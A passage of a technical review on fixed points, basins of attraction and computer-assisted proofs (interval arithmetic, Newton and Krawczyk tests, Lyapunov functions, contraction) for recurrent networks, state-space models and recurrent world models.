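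These limits depend on the arithmetic. With unlimited precision, h' = h + x can count the ones, and a readout can check whether the total is odd. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) analyses one diagonal recurrence under several models of arithmetic and finds that the choice of arithmetic changes what the recurrence can compute. A proof that assumes real numbers may therefore not hold for the program that runs the recurrence.

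Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, study the task of tracking five objects through a long series of permutations, which is hard because the order of the permutations matters. They prove that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems that highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve. Tracking five objects is not one of these problems unless two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which most researchers doubt. In the paper's experiments, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, while an ordinary recurrent network needed only one.

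Shakerinava and colleagues give an exact answer for diagonal models without relying on that conjecture. A single layer can track a set of reversible operations only if their order doesn't matter. Coordinates that shrink, grow or drift can't remember such operations indefinitely, which leaves rotations. Rotations about different centres combine into a drift, so the rotations must share a centre, and then they give the same result in any order. More layers help, and two are enough to track the order of three objects. In the experiments, however, no two-layer diagonal network learned that task well enough to work on long sequences unless training started close to a known solution. One network trained that way worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

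Two changes remove Merrill and colleagues' limit. The first is to use a full matrix that depends on the input, but *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes the computation and memory this requires as prohibitive. Several less demanding designs, including DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, can also track state, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). The second change is to put the nonlinearity back into the recurrence, as *M²RNN* (2026) does for language models, but the exact formulas then no longer apply.

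### Stacked layers and rollouts

Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them makes the output a nonlinear function of the input history, but does not create more fixed points. With a constant input, the state of a stable first layer converges to its only fixed point. Its output then converges too, so the next layer's input approaches a constant, and so on up the stack. If A is fixed in every layer, the stack has one fixed point, which attracts every state. We can also carry bounds up the stack by using the range of one layer's output as the range of the next layer's input, although the bounds get looser with each layer.

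A rollout is different because the model's predictions return as inputs. Suppose the 0.9 unit receives x = 0.1 tanh(2h), computed from its own state. The closed loop is

h' = 0.9h + 0.1 tanh(2h)

and its fixed points satisfy h = tanh(2h), exactly as in the one-unit tanh network. The slope is 1.1 at zero and about 0.917 at ±0.9575, so the loop has two attractors separated by an unstable point. The recurrence has just one fixed point for any constant input, yet in a rollout it stores a bit and corrects errors. The proofs about what linear recurrences cannot compute therefore do not directly apply to rollouts, because they assume that all inputs come from outside.

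Some world models use linear recurrences. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) introduced Recall to Imagine, which replaces the gated recurrent unit in DreamerV3 with layers similar to S4. Its random state z depends only on the current observation, not on h, so that whole sequences can be processed in parallel during training. Recall to Imagine ran up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3. It was also better than DreamerV3 at finding objects in large 3D mazes, and beat human players in three of the four maze sizes. *Hieros* (2023) is another agent whose world models use structured state-space layers.

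In a Recall to Imagine rollout, the action and z both depend on the state, so the fixed points depend on the policy and the nonlinear layers, and no formula gives them. The input bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. In the example above, |x| is at most 0.1, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. If a world model has stable eigenvalues, bounded actions and discrete codes for z as in DreamerV3, the same argument gives a box that contains every rollout under every policy. The box is a sound but very coarse abstraction, since it doesn't show which of the states inside it the model can reach.

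Determining which states a linear recurrence can reach is much harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every state-space model, whether some input sequence produces a particular output, even when A is fixed. Their proof builds a simple computer inside the model, using units with eigenvalue 1 as counters, so it does not cover models whose eigenvalues all lie strictly inside the unit circle, though another proof might. If the input has a fixed maximum length, the problem becomes NP-complete. One could therefore check a 16-step rollout by treating every possible code and action as an input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

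## Computer-assisted proofs that fixed points exist and none is missing

A numerical search ends at a state where the network barely moves, but this doesn't prove that a fixed point exists nearby, because the search can also end at a ghost, a slow region with no fixed point. A computer can supply a proof if the program puts guaranteed bounds on every number it calculates. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, traces such proofs back to 1982, when Oscar Lanford proved that a fixed point conjectured by Mitchell Feigenbaum exists.

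### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. To add [a, b] and [c, d], the program adds a and c and rounds down, then adds b and d and rounds up, so the exact sum always lies between the two results. Multiplication and functions such as tanh work in the same way. If the program applies the update map F to an interval X, the result contains F(h) for every h in X. One calculation therefore covers infinitely many states, which no number of simulations can do. (With several units, X is a box with one interval for each.)

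The bounds are often wider than necessary because the program treats each appearance of a variable as independent, which Rychlik calls the dependency problem. For h between 0 and 1, it calculates h − h as [−1, 1]. The motion of the one-unit network, tanh(2h) − h, lies between 0.097 and 0.173 when h is in [0.1, 0.19], but interval arithmetic gives [0.007, 0.263]. Using smaller boxes reduces the excess width.

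### Proving that a fixed point exists

The contraction test checks that F maps a box into itself and brings any two states in the box closer together by at least a constant factor. If both conditions hold, the box contains exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory that starts in the box converges to it. In the one-unit network with b = 0, F maps [0.9, 1] into [0.946, 0.965] and its slope on [0.9, 1] is at most 0.21, so F has exactly one fixed point in that interval. The slope also bounds the error of a numerical candidate. At 0.9575 the unit moves by less than 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the true fixed point differs from 0.9575 by less than 3.4 × 10⁻⁶/(1 − 0.21), or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.

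This test cannot work at the unstable point, where F pushes states apart. The interval Newton test looks for zeros of the motion G(h) = F(h) − h instead. For an interval X with midpoint m (or any other point in X), it calculates

N(X) = m − G(m)/G′(X)

where G′(X) is an interval that contains the slope of G everywhere in X and must not include zero. By the mean value theorem, any zero of G in X also lies in N(X). This leaves three possibilities:

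- N(X) lies inside X. There is exactly one fixed point in X.
- N(X) and X don't overlap. There is none.
- They overlap partly. Any fixed point is in the overlap, so the program repeats the test there or cuts the interval in two.

On [−0.1, 0.1], the slope of G is between 0.922 and 1. With m = 0.0008, the point that the Gauss–Newton search described earlier reached, N(X) lies inside [−0.00007, 0.00001]. This proves that there is exactly one fixed point in [−0.1, 0.1]. Brändle and colleagues use the same kind of step in their continuous-time networks to find when a trajectory first leaves a region, with a guarantee that they haven't missed an earlier exit.

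With many units, G′(X) is a matrix of intervals and is hard to invert. The Krawczyk test avoids this by using an ordinary matrix A that is close to the inverse of the Jacobian of G at m:

K(X) = m − A G(m) + (I − A G′(X))(X − m)

If K(X) lies in the interior of X, then X contains exactly one fixed point. For X = [−0.1, 0.1] with m = 0 and A = 1, K(X) is about [−0.0078, 0.0078], so the test succeeds.

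The radii-polynomial method applies the same idea to a ball around a candidate h̄. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, state it with two bounds:

‖A G(h̄)‖ ≤ Y

‖I − A G′(h)‖ ≤ Z for every h within a distance R of h̄

Y measures how far the candidate is from solving the equation, and Z measures how far A is from inverting the Jacobian across the whole ball of radius R around the candidate. If Z < 1 and Y/(1 − Z) ≤ R, the ball contains exactly one fixed point, and it is within Y/(1 − Z) of the candidate. For the candidate 0.0008 with A = 1 and R = 0.1, Y is 0.0008 and Z is 0.08, so the fixed point is within 0.00087 of the candidate.

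Hénot and Takayasu demonstrate the method on a three-variable system. They prove that an equilibrium lies within about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of their candidate, a distance smaller than the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers near its first coordinate, 0.67. They then treat an eigenvalue and its eigenvector as unknowns and apply the theorem again to prove that the equilibrium is a saddle.

### Ruling out any others

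All values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so every fixed point of the one-unit network is in [−1, 1]. The contraction test settles [0.9, 1] and, by symmetry, [−1, −0.9]. The Newton test settles [−0.1, 0.1]. That leaves the gaps between them. A box contains no fixed point if it doesn't overlap its own image under F, and five boxes are enough to cover [0.1, 0.9]:

| Box | Its image lies inside |
|---|---|
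| [0.1, 0.19] | [0.197, 0.363] |
| [0.19, 0.36] | [0.362, 0.617] |
| [0.36, 0.6] | [0.616, 0.834] |
| [0.6, 0.83] | [0.833, 0.931] |
| [0.83, 0.9] | [0.930, 0.947] |

The mirror images of these boxes cover [−0.9, −0.1]. In total, 13 boxes prove that the network has exactly three fixed points.

Covering the whole region becomes much harder with more units. The same grid for ten independent copies of this unit would have 13¹⁰ boxes, or about 140 billion. In a network of 1,000 units, cutting each coordinate in half once gives about 10³⁰¹ boxes. Even two variables can require many boxes. Rychlik followed a square of starting states with sides of 0.44 through seven steps of a two-variable map. The program split boxes wider than 0.1 and had to track almost 10,000 boxes at once. Small changes to the splitting rules produced millions of boxes.

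Some networks have a structure that makes a grid unnecessary. For low-rank ReLU networks, the exact method in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* finds every fixed point. *Equilibria and their Stability in Networks with Steep Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2021) shows how to find every equilibrium when the squashing functions are close enough to on-off switches, by working out which combinations of switch states are possible. It mentions recurrent networks as a possible application, but ordinary training does nothing to make the functions that steep.

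A third route is to prove that the whole network is contracting. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) gives a condition for networks of the form dx/dt = −x + φ(Ax + Bu + b), where the slope of φ is between 0 and 1. It is enough to find positive numbers ηᵢ, one for each unit, such that

aᵢᵢ + Σ |aᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1 for every unit i

where the sum is over all the other units j. For any constant input u, the network then has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to it. This check is practical for thousands of units. However, any network that stores a bit in two attractors must fail it, as the one-unit network does with its weight of 2.

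Proving that at least one fixed point exists takes almost no computation. *Learning Topology and Dynamics of Large Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) proves this with Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube into itself has a fixed point. The theorem applies to any network whose update is the tanh of a weighted sum, but it doesn't locate the point or determine its stability.

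### Fixed points that are about to vanish

A ghost is difficult to handle because the proof has to rule out a fixed point where the network almost stops. With b = 0.543, the one-unit network has a ghost near −0.71, where it moves by only 0.005 per step. A box near the ghost overlaps its image unless the box is narrower than about 0.005. The Newton test doesn't help directly because it divides by the slope of G, which is zero at the ghost.

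A tighter bound on the motion is G(m) + G′(X)(X − m), which uses the fact that G is nearly flat. It rules out a fixed point in a box about 0.08 wide, centred on the ghost. As the ghost approaches a true fixed point, the smallest step shrinks to zero. The widest box in which this bound can rule out a fixed point shrinks in proportion to the square root of that step, while the widest box for the simple overlap test shrinks in proportion to the step itself.

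At the exact value of b where two fixed points merge, near 0.533, no box around the merged point can pass an existence test or an exclusion test. An analyst can still prove where the merger happens by treating b as a second unknown and adding the equation that sets the slope of F to 1.

Existence is also harder to prove when an eigenvalue is close to 1. Suppose a one-dimensional network has a slope of 0.999 at the candidate, and the slope changes by at most R within a distance R of it. A then has a magnitude of 1,000, so Y is 1,000 times the motion at the candidate and Z is 1,000R. The two conditions can hold only if that motion is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The loosest cutoff in the earlier table accepts motion of up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so many points that pass it would need further refinement before a proof could succeed.

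In a network that stores a continuous quantity, these difficulties can affect a whole line or sheet of states. The program would then report many undecided boxes. A sound abstraction can leave these boxes undecided and cover them with an abstract state that allows every possible next step, like "middle" in the noisy one-unit example.

### How many fixed points a random network has

Even a perfect test for missing fixed points would be of little use if a network had too many to list. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated the expected number of fixed points in a continuous-time network of N tanh units. The weights are independent random numbers with variance g²/N, and each unit may also receive a random constant input. They integrate the probability density of zero velocity over all states, weighted by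 the determinant of the Jacobian so that each fixed point counts once.

Without inputs, the network has a single stable fixed point when g is below 1. When g is above 1, it is chaotic and the expected number of fixed points grows as e^(cN). The rate c is about 0.2(g − 1)³ just above 1 and approaches 0.264 for very large g. At that limit, a network of 100 units has about 3 × 10¹¹ fixed points and one of 1,000 units has about 10¹¹⁵. In large chaotic networks, all the fixed points are unstable. Strong random inputs can suppress the chaos, though, while exponentially many fixed points remain.

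To check the theory, Stubenrauch and colleagues searched individual networks, most of them with 100 units, from between 1.5 and 10 billion starting states. Some searches were still finding new fixed points when they ended, so the researchers estimated the totals by extrapolation. In the least complete searches, the points found first tended to be closer to the origin than the others, so a partial list can be a biased sample.

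In a large network, nearly all the fixed points lie in a thin shell around the origin, and the chaotic trajectories stay in another thin shell farther out. Trajectories still pass closer to fixed points than random states in their shell would, and the linear model at the nearest fixed point predicts the network's velocity with a correlation of about 0.5. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, add that the fixed points and the trajectories vary most along similar directions. The fixed points therefore describe the dynamics roughly, but not well enough to replace the full network model.

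An average count can be misleading if a few networks have far more fixed points than the rest. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, calculated both the average and the typical number for random ReLU networks. The typical number is smaller but still grows exponentially, and the two growth rates differed little over the range they studied. Extensive searches were feasible only for networks of up to 200 units. Unlike in the tanh case, the attractor lies inside the region that the fixed points occupy, although outside the part that contains the typical ones.

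For a chaotic network of this kind, a complete list of fixed points is impossible in practice and would mostly describe states the network doesn't visit. A safety proof would be more useful if it covered the states the network can reach, whether or not they are near fixed points.

These counts may not apply to trained networks, because they are for networks with independent random weights and training adds structure. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) considers random weights plus a low-rank term. Even with g above 1, strong enough feedback through that term suppresses the chaos, and if the feedback is held constant at such a value, the network has a single stable fixed point. Sussillo and Barak found only 26 fixed points in their 1,000-unit memory network, though their search may have missed some. A trained network can also have exponentially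 many fixed points without chaos, for example when it stores many independent bits.

### Proofs about controllers and recurrent networks

Proving that one solution exists is much easier than proving that a list of solutions is complete. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) used existence proofs in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* to expose failures in controllers that swing a pendulum or a pole on a cart upright and balance it. The controllers included deep networks, small networks and short formulas. A controller has no memory, but it and the simulator form a loop in which each state determines the next, as in a world model with a fixed policy.

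They first ran an evolutionary search for trajectories with the worst scores. If a trajectory seemed to repeat, they tried to prove that a true periodic orbit exists nearby. An orbit of m steps in a system with p variables is a zero of a map with pm unknowns, where each state must equal the simulator's update of the previous one. A version of the radii-polynomial test can prove that the zero exists. The longest orbit they report for one pendulum formula has 1,870 steps and two variables, so the proof involved 3,740 unknowns.

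That formula had an average score of −150 in the simulator its designers trained it for. When Cyranka and colleagues changed only the simulator's integration method, the average fell to −703, and they proved that the pendulum can keep rotating forever, once every 28 steps. They also proved that a similar orbit exists for a formula of their own, in the same simulator they had tuned it in, so an average score may not reveal a permanent failure.

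Deep networks had fewer bad trajectories. For the cart and pole, Cyranka and colleagues proved that a periodic orbit exists under a deep controller with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and they believe this was the first such proof. The orbit may be only a slight wobble, since the proof guarantees an average penalty above −0.914 and perfect balance scores −1. They could not prove the scores of longer bad trajectories under this controller. At each step, the program has to enclose a stretched and rotated box in a new upright one, which adds states that the system can't reach. This problem, called the wrapping effect, grows with the width of the network and the length of the run. The proofs of periodic orbits reduce it by solving for all steps together.

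The same method could prove that a world model has a dangerous rollout, but not that it has none, because the search for candidates is not exhaustive.

Computer-assisted proofs about recurrent networks are rare. In *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, Kuehn and Queirolo (2022) studied networks of the form dx/dt = tanh(Wx) with random, nearly antisymmetric weights. They proved that several hundred Hopf bifurcations occur, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis and a periodic orbit appears. For a network of n units, each proof has 3n + 2 unknowns. In this main example, they already knew the fixed point, because zero is the only one when the weight matrix is invertible. In *Validated computation of patterns in recurrent neural networks*, Queirolo writes that this choice of network avoided the challenge of finding equilibria in large state spaces. The project's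 final report also estimates that validation multiplies the computation required by at least four, and that such methods scale poorly with dimension.

No published interval proof appears to list every fixed point of a trained tanh or gated recurrent network. The largest trained network in the proofs described here is the controller with layers of 400 and 300 units, but its feedback loop carries only four state variables, compared with 1,024 in DreamerV3's smallest recurrent state.

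### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors in the proof, but the theorem is usually about the update map in exact real arithmetic. The program that runs the network rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different map. Some conclusions hold for both. In the one-unit network, F maps [0.9, 1] into [0.946, 0.965], so a program with a total error below 0.035 per step also keeps the state in [0.9, 1]. If the error is at most 10⁻⁷ per step, the state ends up within about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the true fixed point.

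The number of fixed points is less robust to rounding. The map h' = 0.999h + 0.0009 has one fixed point, at 0.9. Suppose a program calculates the update exactly and then rounds it to single precision. Any single-precision state within about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of 0.9 would move by less than half the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so it rounds back to itself. The program therefore has about 1,000 fixed points. A sound abstraction of the program can allow for this by including noise at every step, bounded by the largest possible rounding error.

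Differential equations add another gap, because a computer solves them in discrete steps, and a correct proof about the equation can fail to hold for the program. Rychlik gives an example in which the origin is stable, with eigenvalues −2 and −30. When the equation is integrated with Heun's method, a common choice, and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies small disturbances along the −30 direction by 2.5. The origin therefore repels in the program, and a stable 4-cycle appears that the equation doesn't have.

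The proof program can also contain mistakes. Rychlik's program is meant to prove that every state in the starting square converges to the 4-cycle. The published code drops a box once any point in it comes within 1.3 of the cycle, although the theorem gives 0.1. The larger neighbourhood includes an unstable fixed point near (0, 6.18), which does not converge to the cycle. The published run therefore does not prove the theorem, even though its arithmetic uses guaranteed bounds.

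## Proved regions of attraction

The contraction test in the one-unit network with b = 0 proved that every state between 0.9 and 1 converges to the attractor near 0.9575. The true basin is much larger, since it contains every state above 0. A proved region of attraction is a set proved to lie inside the basin, and it should be as large as possible. If the network never leaves the region once inside, a sound abstraction can use the region as one of its abstract states, as long as the input stays constant.

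The five boxes that ruled out fixed points between 0.1 and 0.9 also give a larger region of attraction. The network maps each box entirely into higher ones, so every state from 0.1 to 1 reaches [0.9, 1] within five steps and then converges. This method needs a grid, which becomes impossible with many units. Lyapunov functions can prove a region of attraction without one.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. It is zero at the attractor and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step or, in continuous time, has a negative derivative along every trajectory.

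The proof must cover a whole level set, meaning all states where V is at most some constant c, because V can fall at a starting state that leads to the wrong attractor. For example, take V = (h − 0.9575)² in the one-unit network. From h = −3 the unit moves to about −1, and V falls from 15.7 to 3.8, but the unit then settles at −0.9575 instead of 0.9575. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) explain in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* that a closed and bounded level set lies inside the basin if V falls at every state in it except the attractor. The next state then has a lower V and is still in the set, so V keeps falling and can stop only at the attractor. The level set that contains −3 also contains −0.5, where V rises, so it fails this test. The level sets that pass are the intervals around 0.9575 that stay strictly between 0 and 1.915.

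The function V = (ln(h/0.9575))² works better. It decreases at every step from every positive state except the attractor, and its sublevel sets fill the whole basin as the level increases. For larger networks, nobody knows in advance which function to use.

### A quadratic function from a matrix inequality

The main recipe for recurrent networks looks for a quadratic function, because a computer can search for one efficiently. Take a network h' = tanh(Wh + b) with a fixed point h*. The first step is to shift the fixed point to zero by writing x = h − h* and v = Wx. The network becomes x' = φ(v), where each unit has its own shifted activation

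φᵢ(vᵢ) = tanh(vᵢ + vᵢ*) − tanh(vᵢ*)

and v* = Wh* + b.

The second step is to bound each activation φᵢ between 0 and the line βᵢvᵢ whenever |vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ. This sector condition is equivalent to φᵢ(βᵢvᵢ − φᵢ) ≥ 0.

The third step is to find a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries, such that

φᵀPφ − xᵀPx + 2φᵀQ(βWx − φ) < 0

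for all vectors x and φ that are not both zero. Here β is the diagonal matrix of upper slopes. The first term is V at the next step and the second subtracts V at the present one. The third term can never be negative for the real activations, because of the sector condition. The first two must therefore add up to less than zero, so V falls. Q sets how heavily the proof relies on each unit's slope bound.

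The left side is a quadratic form in x and φ, so the condition is that the matrix with block rows (−P, WᵀβQ) and (QβW, P − 2Q) has only negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in the unknowns P and Q, so the condition is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Such problems are convex, so standard solvers can handle them without getting stuck at non-global minima. A second inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c inside the region where the slope bounds hold. It requires c wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ² for each row wᵢ of W, which ensures that |vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ on the ellipsoid.

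In the one-unit network, W = 2 and the inequality has a solution exactly when β is below ½. The simplest choice of β is the largest derivative of the shifted tanh on the chosen range. This derivative stays below ½ as long as h is above 0.441, which is 0.517 below the attractor. The level sets are symmetric about the attractor, so the proved region runs from 0.441 to 1.474. It covers 56% of the part of the basin between 0 and 1.

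The sector condition needs only a bound on the ratio φ(v)/v, which is less strict than a bound on the derivative. That ratio stays below ½ down to h = 0, and the proved region grows to the interval between 0 and 1.915.

Any state that enters a proved region after one step is also in the basin. Adding those states to the interval from 0.441 to 1.474 extends it to every h above 0.237, and each further step back roughly halves the remaining gap to the edge of the basin. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* that regions extended this way converge to the exact basin in general, but their description gets more complicated with each step.

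| Method in the one-unit network | States proved to reach +0.9575 |
|---|---|
| Contraction test on one interval | 0.9 to 1 |
| Chain of boxes | 0.1 to 1 |
| Quadratic function, bound on the derivative | between 0.441 and 1.474 |
| The same, extended one step back | above 0.237 |
| Quadratic function, bound on the ratio | between 0 and 1.915 |
| Logarithmic function | above 0 (the whole basin) |

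Quadratic functions miss much more of the basin in many dimensions. With ten independent copies of the unit, the basin of the attractor where all ten are positive contains every state whose coordinates are all between 0 and 1.915. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside this cube is a ball with only 0.25% of its volume, compared with 79% for two copies. A function with box-shaped level sets, such as the largest |xᵢ|, would cover the whole cube.

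The slope bounds cause a further loss because the inequality must hold for every activation that satisfies them, including ones very different from tanh. Two papers on ReLU networks tighten the bounds by linking a unit's inputs and outputs across several time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) does this for individual units, and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) does it for several units together.

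### Tests on control systems

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, developed two versions of this recipe for networks whose activations have slope 1 at the fixed point, as tanh does at zero. The first narrows the sector, which approaches the exact slope as the range shrinks. They prove that its inequalities have a solution if and only if the linear model at the fixed point is stable, so every fixed point with a stable linear model has a proved region, though it may be tiny. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but makes the main inequality harder to satisfy, so their algorithm tries a series of ranges and keeps the best result. The second version compares tanh with a straight line clipped at ±1. Tanh differs from this clipped line by at most 0.2384 times the magnitude of the input.

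La Bella and colleagues tested both regional versions of the condition on a chemical process that neutralizes acid. They trained a network with three state variables on 30,000 measurements and then designed a controller for it. Both regional versions had solutions, but a global version, which would prove convergence from every state, did not. The regional version based on the clipped line gave larger ellipsoids but had numerical problems with more than three network states, while the other worked in every test, with up to 50 states. They report the radius of each ellipsoid but not the share of the true basin it covers, so it is unclear how much of the basin either version misses.

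Scaling this to a world model would be difficult. A quadratic function of 50 variables has 1,275 coefficients, and one for DreamerV3's smallest recurrent state, with 1,024 units, has 524,800. Also, a sector condition on each activation does not cover the products that DreamerV3's gates compute.

There is a faster test for positive systems, whose state variables can never become negative. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) bounds a neural controller between two linear ones. If the loop with the lower linear controller keeps non-negative states non-negative, and the loop with the upper one is stable, then the loop with the neural controller converges as long as it stays in the range where the bounds hold. This rule does not hold for systems in general.

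Their example has two state variables and a feedforward controller, so the network has no memory of its own. The slope bounds hold while x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12.2, and the method proves convergence for non-negative states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12. The calculation took half a millisecond. An older method based on quadratic constraints took about a second and gave a smaller region. A third method found an ellipse whose non-negative part has about six times the area of the 5.12 region, but it checked only sampled points on the ellipse's boundary, so the ellipse is an estimate, not a proven region. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues do not compare any of the regions with the true basin.

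### Learning the function

A Lyapunov function V represented by a neural network can have more complicated level sets than ellipsoids, but training only makes V decrease at the sampled states. A separate program has to check the other states in the region. One option is an SMT solver, which searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions and either proves that none exists or returns a possible counterexample.

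Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build a candidate Lyapunov function V by adding a quadratic term to the squared output of a small network, so that V is positive away from the fixed point whatever the network's weights are. They train the network on a grid to make the region as large as possible, then check the result with the SMT solver dReal. Very close to the fixed point, V and its rate of change are so near zero that numerical errors can hide their signs, so they treat this area separately by bounding the system's derivatives and choosing the quadratic term so that V must decrease there.

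Serry and colleagues also start from a small region they can prove by hand and then enlarge it twice. A bound on the error of the linear model gives a first ellipsoid. An SMT solver then checks how far they can expand it before V stops falling. In their largest test, a power system with four variables, the expansion increased the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of about 11,000.

The second enlargement uses a network W, trained to approximate a function that is below 1 exactly on the basin. The proof needs three facts about W and two levels w₁ < w₂. First, all states with W ≤ w₁ must lie in the expanded ellipsoid. Second, all states in the ellipsoid must have W ≤ w₂. Third, from any state between the two levels, one step must lower W by at least a fixed amount ε and stay in the domain that the verifier checks. Any trajectory that starts with W ≤ w₂ then enters the ellipsoid within a bounded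 number of steps.

They compared two tools for checking these facts, dReal and α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a network's output and splits the domain into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose (branch and bound). On two systems with two variables, dReal took about 400 and 3,500 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took about 360 and 300 seconds. With four variables, α,β-CROWN succeeded, but dReal had not finished after seven days. α,β-CROWN also had the advantage of a GPU. These systems are all very small compared with a recurrent world model.

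*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses SMT solvers to verify regions from which a system with random noise converges with a guaranteed probability.

### Training the dynamics and the region together

The check becomes unnecessary if the model's design ensures that V falls. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, do this for neural differential equations, in which a network outputs the velocity dx/dt. They train a function V alongside the network and replace the part of the velocity that points along the gradient of V. After this replacement, V changes at the rate

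dV/dt = −|∇V| ω (1 − V²)

where ω is another learned function, positive everywhere except at the fixed point. V falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1 and rises beyond that. No trajectory can cross the surface V = 1, so the basin of the learned model is exactly the set where V < 1.

The region is exact for the learned model but only approximate for the system that produced the data. Harting and colleagues tested three two-variable systems and compared the regions with those from a standard method, which searches for a degree-6 polynomial. The shares below are calculated from the precision and F1 scores they report on test states.

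| System | True basin covered by the learned region | True basin covered by the polynomial method | Learned region outside the true basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, mild | 97% | 82% | 0% |
| Oscillator, stiff | 94% | 51% | 0.7% |
| Power system | 94% | 11% | 3.3% |

The learned model can be built from trajectories alone, without the true equations that the polynomial method requires. But up to 3.3% of the states in the learned region do not converge in the real system. The learned model also allows only one fixed point with a known region, and Harting and colleagues leave systems with several such points to future work.

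### Networks that contract by design

A stronger guarantee is that any two trajectories get closer at every step, wherever they start. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives matrix inequalities for this property. For networks of the form h' = tanh(Wh + b), the condition is the inequality above with β = 1, no limit on the range, and ρ²P in place of the P that measures the present state. The distance between two trajectories, measured with P, is then multiplied by at most ρ < 1 at each step. As with the earlier condition for contracting networks, the network then has only one fixed point under a constant input, and it attracts every state.

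The one-unit network passes this test only if its weight is between −1 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every weight matrix that passes this discrete-time test also passes the continuous-time version. The reverse is false, since with a weight of −3, dh/dt = −h + tanh(−3h) contracts to zero, but h' = tanh(−3h) ends up alternating between two values.

Designers can also build in contraction before training. In a recurrent equilibrium network, a linear system exchanges signals with a layer of activations. *R2DN* (2025) reviews a way of writing the network's weights as functions of unrestricted parameters, so that every choice of parameters gives a contracting network. The network therefore stays contracting while ordinary gradient descent trains it. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies such networks to flight control and notes that they can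 represent every stable linear system and every deep feedforward network.

Contraction rules out multistable memory, as does any proof that a network has only one attractor. With the same inputs and ρ = 0.99, a difference between two states could still have 85% of its size after a 16-step rollout, but with ρ = 0.9 at most 19% would remain. A world model that must store whether a door is locked for an entire episode could not do so in a contracting state. It could instead contract separately around each of several attractors, as the one-unit network does above 0.441 and below −0.441.

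The guarantee also assumes that both trajectories receive the same inputs. Two rollouts usually receive different inputs, so the full loop needs a separate proof.

### Proved regions, sampled basins and traced boundaries

The usual way to estimate a basin is to run the network from many starting states. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (Arai, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of 20 binary neurons, each of which keeps its value until its total input passes a threshold. In one network, 200 starting states divided almost evenly among four fixed points. Testing every starting state would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, and each extra neuron doubles that. When the threshold was zero, more than 92% of the 100,000 networks tested had some of their 200 starts end in cycles rather than at fixed points.

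No finite number of runs can test every state in a continuous region. But if 10,000 runs from randomly sampled starting states all reach an attractor, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the states in the sampled region do not.

A third method traces the boundary outward from a saddle, as Eisenmann and colleagues do for ReLU networks. The three methods differ most near the edge of a basin. In the one-unit network, the bound on the derivative puts the edge at 0.441, while 1,000 random starts between −1 and 1 would usually place it within a few thousandths of zero. The unstable fixed point gives its exact position. A state at 0.3 is therefore inside the basin, but the derivative bound cannot prove it, so a sound abstraction would have to treat that state as undecided until a better proof covers it.

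Ghosts cause a different disagreement between simulation and proof. At the one-unit network's ghost near −0.71 (with b = 0.543), a program that counts a unit as settled once its state changes by less than 0.01 in a step would report an attractor whose basin contains every state below the ghost. There is no attractor there, so no Lyapunov function can confirm one, and there is no saddle from which to trace a basin boundary.

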